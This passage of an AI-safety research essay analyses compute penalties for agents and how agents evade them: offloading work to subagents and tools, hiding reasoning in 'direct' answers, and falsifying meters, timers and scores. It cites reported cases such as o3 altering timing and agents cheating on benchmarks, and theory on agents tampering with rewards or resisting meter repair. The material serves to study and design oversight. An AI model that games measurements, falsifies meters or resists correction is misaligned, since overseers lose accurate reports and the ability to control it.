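Over a long enough run, the total chance approaches 1 for any per-step chance h above zero. Keeping the total below 1% over 1,000 steps requires an h of about one in 100,000. Kinniment concludes that the designer would need a very low h, a limited number of steps or some additional technique.

The table also assumes the chance stays constant, which is optimistic. A small escape that cut the ticket price from 0.02 to 0.005 would double the number of tickets the agent examines, as in the earlier example, and so double its chance of finding another escape on the next task. Kinniment warns that such cycles could cause sudden changes from mild behavior to full maximizing.

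Foresight makes things worse too. An agent that plans ahead knows that an escape would save it the cost of searching on every later task. Let e be the share of tickets that are escapes and D the total it would gain on later tasks by having free tickets. The lowest ordinary ticket b that it accepts is then the solution of

(1 − e)(1 − b)²/2 + e(1 − b + D) = c.

With e = 0.001, c = 0.02 and 99 tasks left after the current one, D is about 15 and the agent waits for b ≈ 0.9. Its chance of escaping over all 100 tasks is about 50%, compared with 39% for an agent that considers only the current task.

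The argument therefore works in the direction Kinniment claims, but the protection is weak over long runs. It also depends on escapes being rare among the options the agent considers. For a language model with a solver attached, calling the solver may be the first option it considers. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents.

### Charging for everything the agent causes

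A designer could stop trying to define subagents and extend the removal count to the whole world, so that it includes all the computation the agent's actions cause. The count would be the total compute in the world minus the total in a world where the agent did nothing. It would automatically include computation by tools, copies, employees and forums.

Other people's thinking would count as well. If a million people each spend 10 units thinking about the model's answer, the count rises by 10 million units, more than 6,000 times what the model, the solver and the copy used together. The agent would have a reason to give answers that nobody finds interesting, or no answer at all. A designer who still wanted popular answers would have to lower the charge per unit until an answer that used 10 million units was worth giving. Suppose the designer now charges 0.02 for all 10,001,510 units, the same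 as the previous charge for 1,510. The readers think only about the final answer, so each ticket uses only the original 1,510 units, for which the charge is now about 0.000003. The agent then examines roughly 400 tickets instead of five.

The computation counted against an agent can also be negative, because some actions reduce other people's computation. An agent could run a 1,000-unit search, crash somebody else's 1,000-unit job, and have a total of zero. Ignoring negative totals wouldn't help, since the search and the crashed job have already canceled out. The designer could add up only the increases, but would then need a list of separate processes and a way to match them between the real world and the imaginary one.

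The comparison also depends on when the agent starts doing nothing. Armstrong's 2020 post shows that an agent can avoid the penalty if the comparison restarts at each step and looks only one step ahead. The agent can build a subagent that stays idle for its first two turns, so creating it appears to change nothing. From then on the agent does nothing itself, so its behavior matches the comparison and it incurs no penalty, whatever the subagent does. A copy that stayed idle for two steps before computing would avoid a penalty on computation in the same way.

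We can close this gap by comparing with a world where the agent did nothing from the beginning. The copy wouldn't exist in that world, so its 500 units count no matter when it uses them or who controls it. A backup copy that is ready to call the solver no longer lowers the count either, because the backup wouldn't exist. But somebody has to estimate how much computation would have happened in that world. The longer the agent has been running, the more the two worlds differ for reasons that have little to do with what it searched for.

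### Delegation and ordinary influence

A usable rule would count the computation of the solver and the copy but not that of the million readers. One possibility is to count outside computation only when its result comes back to the agent. This includes the solver and excludes the readers, but it misses a copy that acts on its own conclusions. Counting the computation of every party that shares the agent's goal would include that copy, but it would also include like-minded engineers and miss copies with narrower goals.

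Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting off a variable's effects suggests another rule, under which another party's computation counts only if the agent would have acted differently had that party's thinking been worthless. The model wouldn't call a solver that returned random answers, but it would still answer a user's question if nobody thought about the answer afterward. The rule therefore counts the solver's computation but not the readers'. Combined with the comparison to a do-nothing world, it also excludes the weather service's 50 million units.

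This rule seems better than the others, but it still misjudges some cases. A tutoring program wouldn't write exercises that no student would think about, so the rule would count all its students' thinking as the program's computation, though few people would call a lesson delegation. An agent that publishes its problem as a puzzle and uses the best solution has clearly delegated the work. Yet if publishing the puzzle also benefited it in some other way, it might have published anyway, and the rule would then count none of the solvers' computation. Applying the rule also requires experiments that the agent might recognize. Employees, contractors and forum users fall between the solver and the readers, and a designer would probably have to stipulate where to stop counting.

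### When a reward discourages visible reasoning

Several research groups have trained language models with rewards that favor one kind of computation over another. The researchers mostly wanted faster or more accurate models, but their experiments also give some idea of how models respond to a boundary.

The clearest case concerns hybrid models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. To discourage unnecessary reasoning, some developers give a larger reward for a correct direct answer. The training program may classify a response as direct or reasoned only by how it begins. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined an early version of AutoThink, a model that other researchers had trained with such rewards. On AIME24, a set of competition math problems, its "direct" answers averaged 10,845 tokens and its reasoned ones 11,976. The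 model had learned to open with the marker that ends the reasoning and then reason at length in the answer.

Gan and colleagues respond by limiting the length of direct answers to each question. The limit is twice the average length of the text that follows the reasoning in the model's reasoned responses to the same question. A correct direct answer within the limit earns 2, a wrong one −1, and any direct answer over the limit −2. A reasoned answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. On five sets of math problems, fewer than 10% of the resulting direct answers contained disguised reasoning, and token use fell by about half compared with the original models. The token counts had always been accurate, and the model had only moved its reasoning into responses labeled as direct answers, so a penalty on every token would have caught it.

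A related effect can appear without a reward for brevity. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three hybrid models in direct mode only, using three training methods, and tested them on 120 competition problems. They measured how the models' internal activity differs between reasoning and answering directly, and found that successful training moved activity in direct mode toward that of reasoning mode. Shifting an untrained model's activity in the same direction, without changing its weights, recovered between 92% and 110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy. Shifting trained models' activity back removed between 42% and 79% of the gain in the nine versions that had improved and moved toward reasoning. Shifts in a random direction made almost no difference. Turning off a model's reasoning mode therefore doesn't guarantee that it has stopped reasoning, and a designer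 who counted only the official reasoning would underestimate the model's computation.

### Shifting work to tools and programs

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that standard training in tool use causes models to make redundant tool calls, even for things they already know, which it calls cognitive offloading. Its modified training method reduced calls by 18% on average and slightly improved accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks. The redundant calls arose without any penalty on the model's own tokens, so penalizing those tokens but not tool calls would reinforce an existing habit. They are also evidence against Kinniment's hope that the agent will rarely find a way to move its computation outside the boundary.

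An agent can also move computation back inside the boundary. *AdaTIR* (2026) trained models to avoid unnecessary tool calls and cut the average number of calls by 22.1% to 97.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the average fell from 0.83 calls per problem to 0.02, while accuracy rose by 1.8%. The models also did better when the experimenters blocked tools, which suggests that they had learned to do the work themselves.

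Comparisons between models are weaker evidence. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), models that thought for longer made fewer tool calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. But these were also the stronger models, so we can't conclude that shortening a model's reasoning would make it call more tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that tool calls make up 70% to 98% of the output of two models with reasoning turned off. Removing the reasoning raises this share even if the model makes no more tool calls. If a model's output is 57% tool calls and 35% reasoning, deleting the reasoning alone brings the share of tool calls to 88%.

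Models that write programs can do a lot of work with few tokens. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared two robot agents that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one that called tools step by step and one that wrote code. The code-writing agent had a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. In some episodes, its programs computed things from the robot's camera data that none of the tools could supply. A token count leaves out the steps those programs take, so the 65% overstates the saving in compute. The saving also varied by task. On the simplest tasks, an episode cost slightly more with code ($0.96) than with tool calls ($0.94).

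*SplitReason* (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to pass parts of its reasoning to a model with 32 billion, which raised the small model's accuracy on AIME24 by 28%. The small model still wrote most of the text. However, each of the large model's tokens takes roughly 21 times as many operations, so if the large model wrote one token in ten, it would do about 70% of the computing.

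### Subagents in practice

Coding agents now come with subagents built in. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave OpenAI's Codex 60 randomly drawn tasks, each to build a whole program or library from a description. The agent worked alone in one condition and could start up to 20 subagents at once in the other. Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. If the main agent did as much work as a lone agent would, counting only the main agent would leave out between 62% and 74% of the total cost.

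Much of the subagents' extra computation was unnecessary. On one hard task, a lone agent passed 47% of the tests and an agent with subagents passed 77%. A lone agent told to study the original program's behavior before writing its own version passed 75% at a fraction of the cost. With a newer model, the lone agent passed 88%, and subagents added only two percentage points.

Delegation can be much larger than this. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), one agent directed 141 subagents in proving competition problems with a proof-checking program. The 55 subagents that proved intermediate results used 738 million tokens, about 13 million each. The agent assigned 91 subagents to one problem, and many of them worked on the same difficulty without a new idea.

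A time limit can miss the extra computation when an agent runs subagents in parallel. *AgentDiscover* (2026) ran a search for good solutions to a scheduling problem five times with one agent and five times with four. Four agents found good solutions sooner but didn't spend less. Counting only sequential steps has the same weakness. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) defines a measure called critical steps, which adds the main agent's steps to those of the longest-running subagent in each parallel group. If a main agent takes 10 steps and four parallel subagents take 50 each, the critical steps are 60 and the total is 210, so the system appears to run 3.5 times faster than it would in sequence. Adding 16 redundant subagents that also take 50 steps each leaves the critical steps at 60, but raises the total to 1,010 and the apparent speed-up to 16.8. *From Delegation to Coordination* therefore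 reports total tokens alongside the speed-up.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes agents that start redundant subagents of this sort because their training included a bonus for working in parallel. The developers of Kimi K2.5 countered this with an additional reward term and checks on critical steps, and reduced the bonus to zero during training.

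So models do move work to where a reward favors it, but this reward encouraged delegation directly. A compute penalty would encourage it indirectly, by penalizing the agent for work it does itself. A direct test would penalize a main agent for its own tokens but not for its subagents' tokens, and measure the total computation of both. Lyu and colleagues' comparison could become such a test if they added a penalty on the main agent's tokens and varied its size.

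## How an agent can falsify the meter

An agent can lower its penalty without falsifying any figure by running its search on a stranger's machine. If it has access to the meter, it can instead leave the search where it is and change the reading. The penalty will then be wrong even if the boundary is drawn correctly.

### Compute, reading and penalty

A compute penalty involves three quantities that the earlier examples treated as one: the compute C that the agent uses, the meter's reading M, and the penalty, which is the price p times the reading. The designer hopes that they form a chain:

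action → compute → reading → penalty

An agent that lowers its penalty through this chain has to compute less. If the agent has access to the meter, there is a second route:

action → reading → penalty

An agent can falsify the meter by changing the reading without changing the compute. In terms of the causal experiments above, this changes the meter's mechanism, the rule that turns compute into a reading. The agent might also gain access to the program that stores the price. The table compares these possibilities at a price of 0.05 per unit.

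| What the agent does | Compute | Reading | Price | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and leaves the meter alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Searches less | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Alters the reading | 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Alters the price | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams like this one to work out which variables an agent could gain by influencing. The agent can gain from influencing the reading only if a path of arrows runs from its action through the reading to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent can gain, because an arrow marks a possible influence that may turn out to be weak or absent. Whether the agent gains from the second route depends on the payoffs.

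### What a false reading is worth

Suppose a task is worth 100, and the agent needs 1,000 units of compute to do it. If it leaves the meter alone, it nets

100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

If it spends 5 to make the meter show 10 units, it nets

100 − 0.05 × 10 − 5 = 94.5.

Honesty therefore pays only if the agent expects to lose more than 44.5 by cheating. In general, altering the meter pays whenever

p(C − M) − k > s,

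where k is the cost of altering it and s is the expected sanction, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. A designer who catches one false reading in ten needs a sanction above 445. If the sanction is the loss of the task's value of 100, the designer has to catch more than 44.5% of false readings.

Lowering the penalty per unit, p, to about 0.005 would remove the gain from cheating without any sanction, because hiding 990 units would then reduce the total penalty by only about 5. But an honest agent's penalty for 1,000 units would also be only about 5, which hardly discourages searching.

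The example also understates the gain from altering the meter in two ways. First, one alteration may last for many tasks, so over ten tasks the agent nets 990 by altering the meter once and 500 by leaving it alone. Second, if the altered meter shows 10 units whatever happens, the agent loses nothing by computing more. It then has no reason to stop at 1,000 units, just as the player in the ticket game never stops when tickets cost nothing.

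### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the general case of an agent that can change its own inputs. They divide the world into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a delusion box, a program that the observations pass through on their way to the agent. The program initially passes them on unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it at every step.

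"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four agents modeled on AIXI, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it alter its observations before it receives them. The agents differ only in what they value: one maximizes reward, one tries to reach a goal, one tries to predict its next observation, and one tries to learn as much as it can about its environment. The first three use the box. The reward maximizer sets its reward to the maximum of 1, the goal seeker shows itself the observations that count as success, and the predictor feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the environment behind the box.

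The reward maximizer doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let q be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least q. Leaving it alone is worth at most qr + (1 − q), since honest behavior might earn the full reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

q > 1 / (2 − r).

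In the payoff example, honest work earns 50 out of 100, so r is 0.5 and the threshold is two thirds. Doubling the compute penalty to 0.10 would reduce the honest payoff for the same work to zero and lower the threshold to one half. A higher penalty therefore makes the agent willing to try tampering on weaker evidence that tampering is possible.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of this setting, the best reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Its reward is already at the maximum, so only a change to the agent itself can lower it. An agent that had fixed its meter at 10 units would have a similar reason to stop an engineer from repairing the meter. This weakens the case for sanctions, which work only if the designer can still impose them after discovering the falsification.

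### Two kinds of tampering and their remedies

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the program that calculates the reward and tampering with the information that the program receives. When the reward includes a compute penalty, an agent can tamper with the program by changing the penalty per unit of computation, or with the information by changing the meter reading.

The main example is a robot on a grid that should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, but the robot can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximizer switches both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

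One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward program. An agent that expects to cut the price of compute to zero tomorrow would still evaluate tomorrow's plans at today's price of 0.05, so it gains nothing from the cut. Everitt and colleagues make this precise under the assumptions that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward program has become.

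Even then, two versions of the remedy behave differently. An agent that foresees how a new reward program would change its later choices may want to protect its present program, and in the grid it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as though its present program would govern all its later choices neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The second version looks safer for a compute penalty, because the first might resist a designer who wanted to increase the penalty. But the second also wouldn't protect the penalty from accidental changes.

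Other remedies have the agent treat the intended reward as a fact that it can learn about but can't change. It may learn this reward directly from what the user tells it, or work out which reward program the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The direct method needs a correct model of how the user's messages relate to the user's wishes. The designer has to write this model, because nobody can observe the wishes to check it. The second method needs an agent that can predict what would have happened under the safe policy. Both methods may take a lot of computation, which is awkward when the designer is trying to limit the agent's computation.

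None of this helps if the penalty for computation is set correctly but the meter reading is wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for false information. One is a reward program that sees the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and so could reward one particular policy known to do the task. Such a program exists whenever some deterministic policy does the task reliably, but a designer who could write it might as well program the policy directly.

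The more practical remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera knows what it has done, so its beliefs about the real diamonds stay the same and it gets no reward for the trick. This works if the agent doesn't gain by changing the way it forms beliefs, if its observations sometimes reveal how the task is going, and if the reward program reads the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may look for beliefs that the program misreads.

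### Penalizing the compute itself

Hibbard's idea, applied to compute, is to charge the agent for the compute it believes it has used. An agent that alters the meter still believes it used 1,000 units, so it loses 50 for the compute and 5 for the alteration and nets 45. It would net 50 by leaving the meter alone, so it has no motive to fool the meter and no sanction is necessary.

The agent now has to know how much of the compute is its own. The table shows the payoff example for the worked system, with a task worth 100 and a price of 0.05.

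| What the agent counts as its own | Compute | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model process | 10 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| The model process and the solver | 1,010 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| The model process, the solver and the copy | 1,510 | 75.5 | 24.5 |

An agent that counts only the model process nets more than the agent that falsified its meter, without falsifying anything.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a defense of Hibbard's approach, concedes that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but notes that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways than tampering. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair. This reply works for mistakes that harm the agent. But an agent that leaves its solver outside its boundary suffers no such harm, because the physical facts don't settle where the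 boundary lies.

The distinction between penalizing the meter's reading and penalizing the compute itself is clearest for an agent that plans with an explicit objective. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the program that calculates each reward can only get its compute figure from a meter, so training favors whatever lowers the reading.

### Altered timers

The closest evidence comes from models that try to make programs run faster, because run time is a resource that a timer measures. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs for graphics chips, with measured speed as the reward. In their first implementation, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited a weakness in the timing. This produced a reported speedup of 18 times, although the computation ran no faster.

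Changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop this, so Li and colleagues corrected the timing procedure to cover all the work a program started. They also had a second model inspect any program whose reward jumped, and they capped the reward for unusually good results. In the payoff example, such a cap would reduce the 44.5 payoff from a false reading, but also the reward for a real improvement. The finished model achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

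*InferenceBench* (2026) gave 15 combinations of model and agent software two hours to make a language model answer as fast as possible. An AI judge then inspected each run and flagged 11 of 180 (6.1%) for prohibited behavior. The judge looked for altered timers and other violations, such as substituting a different model, so 6.1% isn't the rate of altered timers alone. One flagged run that involved the timer recorded a speed of 118 million tokens per second and passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers out of 500, against a pass mark of 121.6.

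The judge seems fairly reliable. A human audit of 50 runs found no false positives and one violation that the judge had missed. More time didn't make agents behave better. Three Claude models given up to eight hours improved little or got worse after the first two hours, partly because more of their final runs were invalid, including some that the judge had flagged.

Automatic detection doesn't always work this well. *PerfAgent* (2026), a study of agents that speed up existing software, found many cases of agents lowering the reported times. One benchmark's own detector missed common tricks when used alone, so the study added a second detector and published adjusted scores. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also found agents bypassing the timing of graphics programs, and some submissions hid their code from reviewers. Neither paper gives a rate that designers could use to estimate how often to expect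 this.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, described a similar case in its 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3, asked to speed up a program, altered the timing instead. The report also covers cheating on scores. Overall, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks but in under 1% on a more general set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the code that scored it.

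Some low readings are hard to classify. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes agents that studied how the benchmark tested a program and adapted the program to those tests, much as developers tune software to the work it will do. *PERFOPT-Bench* suggests replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the gain survives, but still draws the line case by case. Its observations come from a limited audit that doesn't estimate how often this happens. A compute meter raises the same difficulty. A model that stores the solver's answers and reuses them does compute less on later tasks, so a low reading is correct for those tasks, even though an earlier search produced the answers.

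In all these cases, the timer measured software that the model had written or set up, not the model's own thinking. They show that rewarding a low reading can produce false readings, but not how often an agent would falsify a meter of its own compute.

### Altered scores

More evidence concerns task scores. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though its post doesn't give a percentage. In some tasks, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

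The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions.

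*SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' measured scores with their real performance. The score was better without a real improvement in 73.8% of evaluations on Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, two sets of optimization tasks. The gap between measured and real performance widened as agents took more steps. This is consistent with longer searches finding more ways to satisfy a measurement, but the gap alone doesn't show that an agent altered anything.

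*EvilGenie* (2025) points the other way. Coding agents cheated far more on its nine ambiguous problems than on its 145 unambiguous ones, and the rate showed no significant trend over time. The study can't rule out that newer models cheat as often as older ones but on harder problems. Still, the result suggests that clear tasks reduce cheating, so the designer of a compute penalty might reduce it by stating plainly which computation counts.

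### A meter beyond the agent's reach

The obvious defense is to put the meter where the agent can't change it, which removes the direct arrow from the action to the reading. In the payoff example, protection raises the cost of altering the meter. Once that cost exceeds 49.5, the agent is worse off falsifying the reading, even without a sanction.

In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), the host, the program that runs the agent, keeps a ledger of the tokens used and enforces the budget. The paper addresses attacks in which an outsider plants misleading or oversized content in the output of the agent's tools to make the agent waste tokens. Its threat model assumes that the outsider can't modify the ledger or the budget rules, so the paper isn't evidence that such a ledger would withstand an agent trying to lower its own recorded usage.

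*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that counts each process's resource use toward the totals of that process and every process above it in the chain that started it, so starting a subagent inside this runtime doesn't lower the parent's total. Before each call, the runtime reserves the maximum the call might use. If it can't later determine the actual use, it counts the full maximum, so an agent gains nothing by making its usage unclear.

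Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They therefore prefer agents with no motive to tamper. A well-placed meter may be good enough for present systems, and it is much easier to build than an agent that reasons correctly about its own compute.

Even if an agent can't falsify its meter, somebody still has to choose what the meter measures. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 5 million tokens, ten hours and a graphics chip. In the token budget, an output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and an input token that the system has already stored counts one tenth as much as a new one. The budget also counts any further calls the agent makes to its own model but, like other token counts, leaves out the work that the agent's programs do on the graphics chip.

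The runtime in *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) deducts one unit from a shared budget for each command that computes something, including compiling or testing a program. Commands that inspect files or record answers use none. These rules suit a benchmark that tests how an agent spreads a limited number of attempts over several problems. They would work less well for limiting search, because a command that runs a huge search uses the same single unit as one that adds two numbers.

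Even a perfect meter sealed inside the model's machine would measure only that machine's work and miss a solver running on a rented server. Under *Agent libOS*, the call to that server would appear as a request and a reply, with their sizes in bytes. To include the solver's 1,000 units, the designer would need a second protected meter on the server, the server owner's permission to read it, and a rule for how much of the server's work to attribute to the model.
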